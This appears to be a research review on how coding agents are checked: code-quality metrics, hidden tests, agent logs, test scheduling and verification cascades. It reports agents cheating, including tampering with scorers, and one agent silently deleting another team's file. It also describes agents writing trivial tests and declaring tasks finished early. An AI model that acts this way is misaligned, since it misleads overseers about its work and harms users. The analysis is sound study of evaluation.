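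None of the models completed an entire problem without failing a test. The last figure is so low because a mistake in the second stage can spoil every later stage. The drop from 66.8% to 28.1% comes from errors and unusual cases that the specification didn't spell out, not from mistakes carried over from earlier stages.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. "Structural erosion" measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a mass,

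mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity counts the separate paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten with a complexity of 2 and 25 lines. The large one has a mass of 200 and the small ones 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%. GPT-5.5's programs averaged 49% and Claude Opus 4.7's 76%.

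Erosion rose over the stages in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written Python projects. Prompting agents for good design made their initial code cleaner, but it then deteriorated just as fast. These prompts also raised the cost per stage by an average of 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

A computer can calculate both measures in moments. Finding out whether they matter takes longer, because somebody has to extend the program. The evidence so far is mixed. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agent Debt Is Broken Behavior, Not Messy Code* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises two studies of agents working on code that other agents wrote. In both, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code than when they started from human code. In CodeThread, standard measures of maintainability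 didn't explain the difference. In SWE-Maintain, two-thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed earlier tests, and where the inherited code passed those tests, the disadvantage was indistinguishable from zero.

If that holds up, rerunning the old tests after every change would help more than penalising untidy code. Such a penalty would also be easy to game. An agent could cut the example program's erosion from 67% to zero by splitting its large function into three arbitrary pieces, which would probably make the code harder to read.

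### How often current agents cheat

To count cheating, someone has to examine what an agent did as well as what it produced. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The differences among the 20 models are enormous:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
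| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

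OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But the rates of Google's two Gemini models in the table differ by a factor of almost eight, so the developer's name alone is a poor guide to a model's rate. The average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would have a rate of 0.8%.

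The checks alone probably don't explain these figures, because the models faced the same scenarios and some almost never took the shortcut. Differences in training presumably explain much of the variation, but the tracker compares finished models, so its results don't show which part of their training mattered.

### What a trustworthy hidden test costs

A held-out test is useful only if it accepts every correct program and rejects the faulty ones. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the work needed to create such tests. In its benchmark, agents rebuild 17 open-source projects from written specifications, starting with an empty folder. Language models drafted the specifications and tests from the original projects. The tests couldn't depend on how the original code was organised, because an agent's program might be organised quite differently.

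Each task then went through rounds of validation. A version of the original project had to pass every test. Reviewers examined a leading coding agent's attempt at the task to see whether the tests required anything that the specification didn't state. Finally, the researchers took working programs and broke them, emptied them or added forbidden shortcuts, then confirmed that the tests rejected each one.

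The first 11 tasks needed a total of 28 rounds of review, and one of them needed four. The reviews found tests that accepted a program that broke a stated rule, and a set of programming tools that already contained the software the agent was supposed to write. A person still had to inspect each task for one to two hours.

This care is necessary because a task counts as solved only if every test passes. The suites average about 340 tests. If one test in a thousand rejected correct programs, about 29% of suites would contain at least one such test, and an agent could fail them even with a correct program.

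The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on the 17 tasks. GPT-6 Astra with Codex solved 15, despite having no visible tests. Many of the projects are well known, so the models had probably seen the original code in training. Of the 306 runs, 134 passed, 121 submitted a program that failed at least one test, and 51 never got a complete result, mostly because they ran out of time or didn't submit anything. Of the 121 failed programs, 95 passed at least 90% of their tests.

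Every agent failed one task, a set of navigation filters. The best attempt passed 316 of 320 tests. The reference program passes all of them, so the task is possible, but a test could still depend on something the specification leaves unclear. Only inspecting those tests again could rule this out.

Inspecting the whole benchmark took roughly 17 to 34 hours, at one to two hours per task. Spread over the 306 runs, that is three to seven minutes each, not counting the work of building the system that drafts and validates the tasks. The time per run falls with each new model evaluated. The researchers also offer the hidden tests as a reward for training. Tests used that way are no longer held out for the models trained on them, so someone would have to build and inspect another suite to evaluate those models.

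## Records of agents at work

Command logs show which checks an agent ran while it worked, which hidden tests of the finished work don't show. Engineers' accounts of long projects give some of the reasons for an agent's choice of checks.

### Compiling often, running the product less

For *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) asked six models to build the same small web service, a task manager with seven components. The study mainly compared design document formats, so each model made 15 attempts, three for each of five formats. The experiment's software also logged each time an agent compiled its code and whether it ever ran the finished demo. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the results out of 10.

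| Model | Compile attempts per trial | Share that passed | Trials with a demo run | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 53% | 15 of 15 | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 61% | 12 of 15 | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 13% | 8 of 15 | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.7 | 17% | 6 of 15 | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7 | 22% | 3 of 15 | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 | 10% | 0 of 15 | 6.35 |

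Every model compiled at least twice per trial on average, but how often they ran the demo ranged from always to never. Canedo concludes that less able agents test their own products less. This holds at the two ends of the table but less so in the middle. GPT-5 scored higher than Haiku and ran the demo less often, and Gemini Flash scored higher than Gemini Pro without ever running it.

The time each step takes probably doesn't explain the gap between compiling and running. The service kept its data in memory and used no outside packages, so the demo should have taken seconds, much like the compile. Compile errors are a likelier cause. GPT-5 got about one clean compile for every two trials and Gemini Flash about one for every five, estimated by multiplying attempts by the pass rate. An agent that is still fixing type errors has less reason to try the demo. But Gemini Flash had turns left, since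 it stopped after an average of 12.5 out of a possible 50.

A working demo is also weak evidence about a program's design. In three extra trials, Canedo asked Sonnet to build the same features but gave it no design. Each time, Sonnet built a complete service with a working demo but didn't use the message system that the design documents specified for communication between components. The judge's architecture scores averaged 3.0, compared with 7.7 when Sonnet had the design in plain prose. An automatic check of the code found no violations in either case.

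### Stopping at an easy test

An agent can also run a test and learn little from it. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a pattern seen while training and evaluating large coding agents. The agent guessed in its written reasoning which tests the evaluation would run. It then wrote a couple of easy tests and declared the task finished as soon as they passed, without covering unusual cases.

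Fu illustrates this with an example from Google DeepMind's research. An agent has to write a function that processes lists. It tests only that an empty list produces an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The agent hasn't altered a test or tampered with the scoring, so a monitor that looks for cheating has nothing to flag.

Fu blames both reward-seeking, which Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, and the model's suspicion that it is being evaluated. One figure that Fu cites fits poorly with the second cause. During an OpenAI training run, the share of reasoning that mentioned evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests, which coding tasks resemble more closely. However, a model could still try to satisfy a grader without mentioning one.

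According to Fu, this behaviour tends to get worse as models become more capable, but Canedo's strongest model tested its work the most. These observations are compatible because Canedo recorded whether an agent ran the demo, while Fu looked at how demanding the tests were. Fu gives no counts, so the pattern could be common or rare. Forcing the agent to continue in a loop helped considerably, which suggests some of these agents had stopped before doing all they could.

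### Browser tests on long jobs

Most accounts of longer projects were written by companies about their own products. These companies rarely build the same thing twice under different conditions, so their explanations are hard to test. One of the projects below cost nearly $20,000, so a controlled experiment on this scale, with ten runs under each of two testing schedules, would cost about $400,000.

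Agents in these accounts also stopped early. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes agents that built a web application over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. A later session would sometimes see that much of the application existed and declare the job done. To prevent this, Anthropic had the first agent list more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and mark them all as failing. The agents also used browser automation to try each feature as a person would, according to an online summary of the post, although the tool couldn't detect some things, such as a browser's own pop-up alerts.

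Anthropic's later post on harness design for long-running apps (March 2026) makes a rough comparison between two systems that built a program for making video games. The first was a single agent. Its program's editors looked plausible, but the characters in the game appeared on screen without responding to the controls. The second system divided the work among a planner, a builder and an evaluator. The builder added one feature at a time, and after each stage the evaluator clicked through the running program and could reject the work. One stage had 27 criteria. The second system's game was playable, but it cost over 20 times as much to produce.

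The comparison can't isolate the effect of the browser tests, because the planner also expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features, and each system built the program only once. The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment. Early versions found real faults but approved the work anyway, or tested only the obvious uses of a feature. Even the adjusted version missed bugs in deeply nested features.

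Each browser evaluation took time. In an earlier experiment on web design, the agents built and evaluated pages over 5 to 15 rounds, and full runs took up to four hours. Later designs were generally better, but the developer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. So even an evaluator that uses the finished page can be a poor proxy for the taste of the person who wanted it.

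When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, became available, Anthropic stopped running the evaluator at every stage and ran it only at the end of the build. In a music-editing program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator still found important gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button captured no sound. Because the model and the schedule changed together, the result doesn't show how much checking less often reduced quality. Anthropic concludes that the evaluator is worth its cost only on work that the model can't yet do reliably alone.

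### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines over two weeks, at a cost of nearly $20,000. Zhao and colleagues later tested this compiler with SpecBench.

Carlini found that agents have no sense of time and will "happily spend hours running tests instead of making progress". The test program therefore had a quick mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed fixed, so the agent could recognise when a change broke a test in it, but the samples differed between agents. Together, 16 samples of 10% would include about 81% of the tests, and 16 samples of 1% about 15%. If a change breaks one test, that test has a 90% chance of being outside the agent's own sample when the sample is 10%, or 99% when it is 1%,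 and someone else then has to find the fault.

Near the end of the project, new features began to break old ones often. The quick mode may have let some of these faults through, though Carlini doesn't make that connection. He responded with stricter enforcement and continuous integration, which tests each change automatically as it enters the shared code. Regressions also hampered attempts to fix the compiler's remaining limitations.

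The most demanding check was to compile a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When the kernel failed, all 16 agents met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script could compile more of those files with GCC to narrow the search.

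Each of these runs still had to build and try a kernel, so the check probably became no cheaper. It did become more informative, because a failure now pointed to a few files instead of thousands, and different agents could work on different faults. (Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those required a further search.)

The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites and built a working Linux for three kinds of processor. On one of them, a piece of the kernel's start-up code must fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that step. A test that checked only whether Linux started would pass despite this substitution.

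The programs the compiler produced also ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations off, although one agent was assigned to improve them. Carlini doesn't say whether any test measured their speed, so the cause could be a missing check or the limits of the model. An outside compiler designer, Chris Lattner, thought the compiler resembled a competent textbook implementation, according to Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*.

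### When compiling becomes expensive

*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, February 2026) describes a system that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran for a week to build a web browser. (A different Lin led the study of bug repair without execution.) The system had up to several hundred agents working at once and made about 1,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, per hour at its peak.

Cursor at first required every commit to be completely correct. A single typo could then halt the whole system, as many agents left their own tasks to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Such a rule is also hard to sustain when agents commit quickly. If a full check took five minutes and commits had to pass one at a time, only 12 could pass in an hour.

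Cursor therefore let agents commit code with small errors and relied on other agents to fix them. Lin reports, without giving figures, that the error rate stayed low and steady, and suggests having an agent regularly repair a separate copy of the code before release. An R&D World interview about what appears to be the same project mentions "a lot of bugs at the end", although the browser could display Google's home page.

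A steady error rate also gives no information about properties that no check measures. Cursor had assumed that agents would keep the browser reasonably fast, but they needed explicit instructions and enforced time limits to balance speed against their other goals. Agents also wrote code that gradually used up memory or froze, which a person at the keyboard would have noticed. This is among the clearest reports of drift in a large project, though Cursor added the instructions and the time limits together, so either could have accounted for most of the improvement.

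In the same project, a check that is usually quick became slow. The browser began as one large program, and hundreds of agents compiling it on one machine overloaded the disk. The system came to spend more time compiling than writing code. In a later run, agents split the browser into many self-contained parts. They then spent far less time waiting for the compiler, and the system did several times as much work.

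Here, a faster check increased output. Lin doesn't report whether agents also compiled more often or wrote better code, which we would need to know to study their behaviour. The later run also had different instructions, including a list of banned libraries.

### Turning slow reviews into quick rules

"Harness engineering" describes gradual decay in a codebase at OpenAI. In five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven had Codex write all of its code, about a million lines. Codex copied patterns already in the project, including poor ones. The engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up the results, but they couldn't keep up.

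They replaced much of this work with automatic rules. For example, the code for each area of the business had six layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers could run in only one direction. A linter, a program that reads code to find rule violations, enforced this rule. Its error messages gave the agent instructions for fixing the problem. On a regular schedule, other agents searched for departures from the project's principles and proposed small repairs. OpenAI says a person could review most of these repairs in under a minute.

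The team also gave agents a browser, logs and performance measurements for their own copy of the product. This made it practical to tell an agent to make a service start within 800 milliseconds, because the agent could measure the result and try again. The team kept few checks that could block a change, and often reran flaky tests instead of waiting for someone to fix them. It argued that waiting would lose more time than correcting mistakes later, but that the same policy would be irresponsible in a project where changes arrive slowly.

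OpenAI published no measure of code quality before and after these rules, and says it doesn't know how coherent the design will remain over several years. The account is stronger evidence that engineers found constant manual clean-up too much work than that the rules stopped the code from getting worse.

In *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed history of a similar change. For 12 weeks, one of them, a software engineering professor, used Claude agents to build a system that makes documents accessible to people with disabilities. The agents wrote 420,000 lines of production code, and the professor read almost none of it. The project had 18,662 commits, about 222 a day. Spending five minutes on each would have taken more than 18 hours a day.

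Light checks ran before each commit, fuller ones before a merge and the strictest before a release. The engineer also had a group of agents audit the code against the intended design. When the project outgrew an agent's context window, the engineer divided the audit into zones. These audits were expensive, their verdicts varied from one run to the next, and the code kept drifting from its design.

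The engineer recorded each zone in a machine-readable catalogue, listing its files, its boundaries and the checks that applied to it. Ordinary programs could then use the catalogue to enforce the design, and they replaced the audit agents zone by zone. The cost per run presumably fell a great deal, but somebody first had to work out what the audits were actually meant to detect. By the end, the project had 577 custom code-analysis rules, and its tests, rules, documentation and tools came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times as much as the product.

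Even with quick checks, agents wasted effort when they learned the rules by breaking them. An agent would finish an edit, fail a check, and then have to recover the context it needed to fix the edit. The engineer therefore added a program that looked up which rules applied to the files an agent was about to change and put those rules in the agent's instructions.

Some failures came from checks that covered too little, rather than from the cost of checking. Users reported that some documents passed standard accessibility checkers but had lost some of their original meaning. For example, a checker can easily confirm that a picture has a text description, but judging whether the description conveys what the picture shows is much harder. In response, the engineer built new checks based more closely on the accessibility standard.

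Davis and colleagues generalize from this case, proposing that fast agents expose recurring failures and that an engineer keeps up by turning each kind of failure into a lasting rule. The case's history fits this theory, but the same person built the system, kept the notes and led the analysis. A second author independently classified ten of the 88 recorded incidents and mostly agreed with the first classification, which supports the labels. However, the notes include only failures that the engineer noticed.

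The engineer accepted work that showed no sign of failure. In one two-day period, agents converted about 100,000 lines of code to another language, "with no defects observed under the project's checks". Since hardly anyone read the code, a fault outside those checks would not have appeared in the record. The engineer also applied the same methods to two smaller projects and made faster early progress, but new kinds of failure appeared in both.

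### Other projects and a comparison group

Amplifying, a site that tracks agents' activity on GitHub, found no recorded human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 agent-written changes that public projects accepted in May and early June 2026. The sample included only projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. It is small, and people may have read some of the changes without leaving a record.

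Some teams also monitor the product after release. CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, published an account of agents working on the KubeStellar project. One program checked build status every 60 seconds, while another queried data from real users once an hour and filed a report if errors rose sharply. Such a query takes little time or money and reflects how people use the product. But it works only after release, and it doesn't detect a confusing page or a wrong answer that raises no error.

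None of these accounts shows what would have happened without agents. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by comparing open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. It estimates Cursor's effect by subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first. For example, if complexity rose by 15% in adopting projects and 5% in the others, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points.

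Projects that adopted Cursor produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded. Code complexity and the number of warnings from static analysis, which examines code without running it, rose and stayed higher. He et al. also found that these increases contributed to the later slowdown. This is better evidence of lasting decay in code quality than any company's description of its own project, although the two groups may have differed in ways the matching did not account for. For instance, a team might adopt Cursor just as it begins a burst of new work.

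Static analysis usually costs much less than human review, so cost alone probably doesn't explain why the warnings accumulated. The projects may not have run static analysis, or may not have required anyone to act on the results. The study measured the effect of adopting Cursor, not of any particular check. Comparing adopters that block changes that add warnings with adopters that don't would show more directly whether enforcing static analysis prevents the decay.

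## Studies of how to schedule costly checks

Cursor, Anthropic and Carlini worked out largely by trial and error how often to run their slow checks. A simple rule makes the choice explicit. Run a check when

chance of a defect × chance that the check detects it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a change has a 5% chance of containing a serious defect, an end-to-end check detects 80% of such defects, and catching one before release saves $500. The check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20. It is worth running if it costs $8 in machine time, but not if it takes an hour of an engineer's time at $100.

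Earlier checks lower the value of later ones. If unit tests have removed 70% of the defects, a change that passes them has only about a 1.6% chance of containing a defect, and the end-to-end check is worth about $6. False alarms reduce that value further, because somebody has to investigate each one.

The result of a check must also be able to change what happens next. In *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model decides which programs to test and is instructed to request a partial test only if at least two plausible results would lead to different decisions.

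The cost is the only quantity in the rule that is easy to measure. The chance of a defect varies with the model and the task, and estimating it takes many random audits. A run of 60 clean audits shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of detectable defects is below about 5%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean audits. A developer can estimate the detection rate by planting faults and counting how many the check finds, though real faults may be subtler than planted ones.

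The loss is the hardest to estimate, especially for drift. A change that slows a program's start by 10 milliseconds does almost no harm, so the rule would never justify spending $20 to look for it. Yet a hundred such changes add a second. A developer who applies the rule to one change at a time will therefore neglect the properties that decay gradually.

### Timing checks within a run

*SWE-VERIFIER*, published in October 2026, examines at which steps an agent should propose several actions and let a verifier choose. In a preliminary study, the researchers varied these steps while MiniMax-M2.7 attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agent proposed five actions each time.

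| When the agent compared actions | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| At every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |
| At every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68× |
| While fixing the fault | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35× |
| While validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97× |
| Near the end | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |

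Comparing actions only near the end did best, but each schedule had a single run. The best and worst differ by eight tasks, and the success rate without a verifier had a spread of 1.4 points over three runs, so the ranking may be chance. The differences in cost are much clearer. Comparing actions at every step more than doubled the bill without a detectable benefit. (The costs for the schedules based on phases leave out the separate model that recognised which phase the agent was in.)

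The researchers then trained a small verifier, with 4 billion parameters, to do both jobs. It scores each action the agent proposes, requests alternatives when the score is low, and picks among them. MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.47% of tasks without the verifier and 77.20% with it, at 1.09 times the cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the verifier's training data, the success rate rose from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost.

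The first of these gains, 1.73 points, is close to the spread between runs (1.40 points without the verifier and 0.87 with it). A similar gain on a second model makes luck a less likely explanation. But one variant of the verifier reached 76.93% while requesting alternatives at only 0.45% of steps, or about once in every five tasks. Those few comparisons would have to be very well chosen to account for seven more solved tasks. The reported costs also leave out the small verifier's computing, although it reads every step.

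This verifier ranks actions by reading them, without running tests, so the study is only indirect evidence about when to run an hour-long trial. But it shows that a check can disturb the agent's work. When the researchers told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to offer varied ones, success fell to about 70%. The agent's work differed most from normal as it moved from exploring the code to fixing it.

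### Cascades for many candidates

When a system produces hundreds of candidate programs, it can use a cascade, a sequence of checks that starts with those needing the fewest resources and passes only the surviving programs on to the next. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a well-known example, a language model rewrites existing programs, automatic evaluators score the results, and the model then rewrites the promising ones further.

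Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes three tiers of checks. Validation checks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's main logic. Verification runs the program to see whether it meets the requirements, and evaluation measures how well it performs. A program that fails validation does not go on to the other two tiers, which take more computation.

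Suppose a system has 1,000 candidates. Compiling takes 2 seconds, the tests take 1 minute, and a full trial takes 20 minutes.

| Stage | Candidates entering | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | 1,000 | 0.6 hours |
| Tests | 600 | 10 hours |
| Full trial | 150 | 50 hours |

The cascade takes about 61 machine-hours, compared with 333 if every candidate gets the full trial. The tests use 10 hours and avoid 450 trials, which would have taken 150 hours. The remaining trials account for most of the total, so a faster compiler would save almost no time.

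*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) uses a cascade to search for better rules for deciding which parts of a language model's working memory to discard, a task called KV cache eviction. Nearly every candidate passed the syntax check, and 30–40% of those passed a small quality test. In a larger run, about 12% survived the whole cascade. The paper reports a saving of about eightfold, which would make sense if only one candidate in eight reached the last stage. If 30–40% reached it, the cascade could have saved at most a factor of about three compared with giving every candidate the last test.

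Designers also have to decide how strict each stage should be. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026), which evolves parts of an optimisation program, fully assesses a candidate only if its result on small problems ranks in the top 20% of all results so far. This standard rises as the search improves, whereas a fixed pass mark might eventually let almost everything through.

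When scores are noisy, the top-ranked candidates include many that were merely lucky. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) recommends retesting the best candidates on a larger set of problems to see whether their advantage holds. It estimates that retesting the top 20% costs half as much as testing every candidate on the larger set. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) applies the same precaution to an agent system that modifies itself. The system screens each change first, then adopts it only if the pass rate in a complete evaluation beats the baseline.

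### What a screen throws away

An early check can also reject a good candidate. If 20 of the 1,000 programs in the example are excellent and the one-minute tests wrongly reject 30% of those 20, six excellent programs never reach the full trial.

The time saved can more than make up for this. In the 333 hours that full trials of 1,000 programs would take, the cascade could process about 5,500. If the new programs are as good as the first ones, about 110 would be excellent and 77 would survive. But this works only if the tests reject excellent programs more or less at random. If the best design spends two minutes building an index and then answers every query much faster, a one-minute limit would reject every program that uses it, no matter how many the system produced.

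The loss can then spread, because rejected programs don't become starting points for new ones. *Scaling Science* (2026) warns of a similar problem in automated research, where quick simulations decide which ideas get a physical experiment. False positives waste experiments, while false negatives keep valuable ideas from being tested. The simulations' bias may also grow as their results influence what the system explores next.

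Dai and colleagues measured how often a screen makes this mistake. Their system, EvoAlloc, searched for better programs on two tasks. The first was to arrange 26 circles in a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The second was to get a small language model to solve 30 competition mathematics problems, for example by asking it several times and taking the most common answer. A language model chose which candidates to test fully, and the system also tested a random 30% of the rejected ones.

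| Task | Rejected programs tested | Better than the program they modified | Best found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 132 | 33 (25%) | 6 (4.5%) |
| Circles | 296 | 91 (31%) | 22 (7.4%) |

These totals cover five runs of each task. At the same rates, the rejected programs that nobody tested would have included about 14 more record-breakers on the mathematics task and 51 on the circles task, or roughly 3 and 10 per run. These estimates are too high, because each new record makes the next one harder to beat. Still, the screen regularly discarded the best program so far, even though it looked efficient.

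On the mathematics task, the partial test was part of the trouble because it used only 8 of the 30 problems, once each, while the full test used all 30 three times. For example, two programs each solved 3 of the 8, but in the full test one set a new record of 40.0% and the other scored only 28.9%. In one run, the allocating model later adopted a rule that reserved full tests for programs that solved at least 4 of the 8, which would have kept both programs from being fully tested.

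The audits seem to have improved the screen as well as rescuing good programs it had rejected. When Dai and colleagues hid the audit results from the allocating model, but still tested the same share of rejected programs and kept the good ones, the average final score fell from 39.6% to 32.2% on the mathematics task and from 2.547 to 2.446 on the circles. The mathematics scores varied a lot between runs (by 6.8 and 4.1 points), so the size of this effect is uncertain.

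EvoAlloc needed 59–82% fewer full tests to reach the final score of a system that fully tested every candidate. When both systems spent their whole budget of full tests, EvoAlloc didn't use fewer tokens, because it generated more candidates. The search and the final score used the same 30 mathematics problems, so the programs may have adapted to those particular problems.

In *Janus* (2026), a language model writes several programs that predict how well a candidate will do. The system uses the results of expensive checks to adjust the programs' parameters and decide which programs to keep. Predictors used to screen candidates can improve this way, but if only the candidates they favour get the expensive check, the system gets little evidence about good candidates they wrongly reject.

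### Guiding a search and making the final choice

*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to divide a budget between checks that guide a search as it runs and a final check that decides which candidate to keep. A scaffold is the program around a language model that organises its queries and tools. Two systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, each tried to improve scaffolds for four kinds of task, including answering questions and following instructions. The search could use 300 questions per task, and about 300 others were held out for testing.

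The table gives the held-out score out of 100, followed by the cost as a share of the cost of asking every candidate every question. Each result is an average over four tasks with three runs each.

| Checks used | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| None; keep the last working program | 50.4 (0%) | 59.1 (0%) |
| Final selection only | 67.8 (22%) | 64.0 (23%) |
| A random half of the questions | 69.1 (42%) | 68.9 (49%) |
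| Cascade | 69.5 (47%) | 70.1 (56%) |
| All questions | 69.7 (84%) | 70.9 (99%) |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 70.8 (44%) | 72.3 (46%) |

(Programs that failed to load cost nothing, which is why asking all questions cost less than 100%.)

When candidates were checked only at final selection, the check used rounds of elimination. Every candidate answered 30 questions, the best 30 candidates went on to a longer test, and the last eight answered all 300. This recovered most of the difference between no checking and full checking with ShinkaEvolve, but less than half with AdaEvolve. A final check can only choose among the candidates the search produced, and a search without feedback may not produce any good ones.

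The bottom four rows are too close to rank with confidence, since scores on a single task sometimes varied by several points between runs. Still, asking half of the questions did almost as well as asking all of them. Asking a random half makes the check less precise but doesn't permanently exclude any kind of question, so it reduces the work of checking while leaving coverage much the same over many candidates.

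Luo and colleagues' own method tests the first ten candidates on all 300 questions and later ones on 60, then runs an elimination at the end. Of those 60 questions, 54 are the same for every candidate. Suppose two scaffolds each answer 70% of questions correctly, and on 10% of questions one is right and the other wrong. The measured difference between their scores will typically be off by about 8 percentage points if each answers a different random 60 questions, but by about 4 if both answer the same 60. Matching that precision with separate questions would take about four times as many.

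For the shared set, Luo and colleagues picked questions that some early candidates got right and others got wrong, because a question that every candidate passes can't separate them. Replacing these with random questions lowered the average score by 2.9 points, and removing the final selection lowered it by 1.7. But the search can overfit to a fixed set of questions. The final elimination on all 300 reduces this risk, though properties that none of the 300 measures can still drift.

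### Choosing which tests to run

Software companies faced a similar choice long before coding agents. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon et al., 2017) reported that Google couldn't run its regression tests separately on every change. Very few tests failed, and those that did were usually close to the changed code. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica et al., 2019) described a model that Facebook trained on past test results to choose tests for each change. The model halved the machine cost of testing, while developers were still told about more than 95% of individual test failures and 99.9% of faulty changes.

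The second percentage is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and running any one of them reveals it. Selection works because of this redundancy, which doesn't help when only one rarely chosen test measures a property. A model trained on human programmers' changes could also make poor predictions about an agent's changes if agents break different things.

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) applied test selection to agents. Its tool reads a Python project and maps each source file to the tests that probably depend on it. Tests that directly exercise the changed code rank highest, followed by tests with weaker links to it, such as a shared file or an import. The agent looks up the files it has changed in the map, runs the listed tests and fixes any failures before submitting its patch.

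They tried this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Without the map, the agent's patches broke 6.08% of the tests that had previously passed. With it, they broke 1.82%. Telling the agent to write tests first, without saying which existing tests were at risk, raised the figure to 9.94%.

These differences come largely from a few patches that broke many tests. Two patches written without the map broke every test in their projects' lists, 402 in total. With the map, the agent's patch for one of those tasks broke 12 tests, and for the other it submitted nothing. If these two tasks are excluded, the rates are 1.8% without the map and 1.7% with it. The number of patches that broke at least one test fell only from 26 to 25. The map may have prevented the two large failures, but the experiment doesn't show that it made ordinary patches safer. The increase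 with test-first instructions also came mainly from a few tasks.

The agent submitted an empty patch on 26% of tasks when it had the map, up from 14% without it, so fewer patches reached the tests. It solved 29 tasks instead of 31. A developer who measured only broken tests would miss these drawbacks, because an empty patch can't break a test.

Selection can also reduce the cost of testing the agent itself. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) looks for a subset of benchmark tasks that can predict an agent's performance when the testing budget is limited. Each test is a complete agent run, so leaving one out saves much more than skipping a unit test. But a subset chosen to predict the overall score may miss rare failures that hardly affect it.

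### Combining reading with running

Some systems supplement tests with a model that reads code. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had an agent make 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified and compared ways of choosing one. A single attempt succeeded on 34.4% of tasks. At least one of the 26 was correct on 64.4%, the most that any method of choosing could achieve.

| Method of choosing | Tasks solved |
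|---|---|
| Running tests | 43.7% |
| Reading the agent's work | 42.8% |
| Both | 51.0% |

For the first method, another agent wrote new tests for the bug, and the project's existing tests filtered out patches that broke something. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the new tests distinguished the top correct patches from the top incorrect ones. A few passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one.

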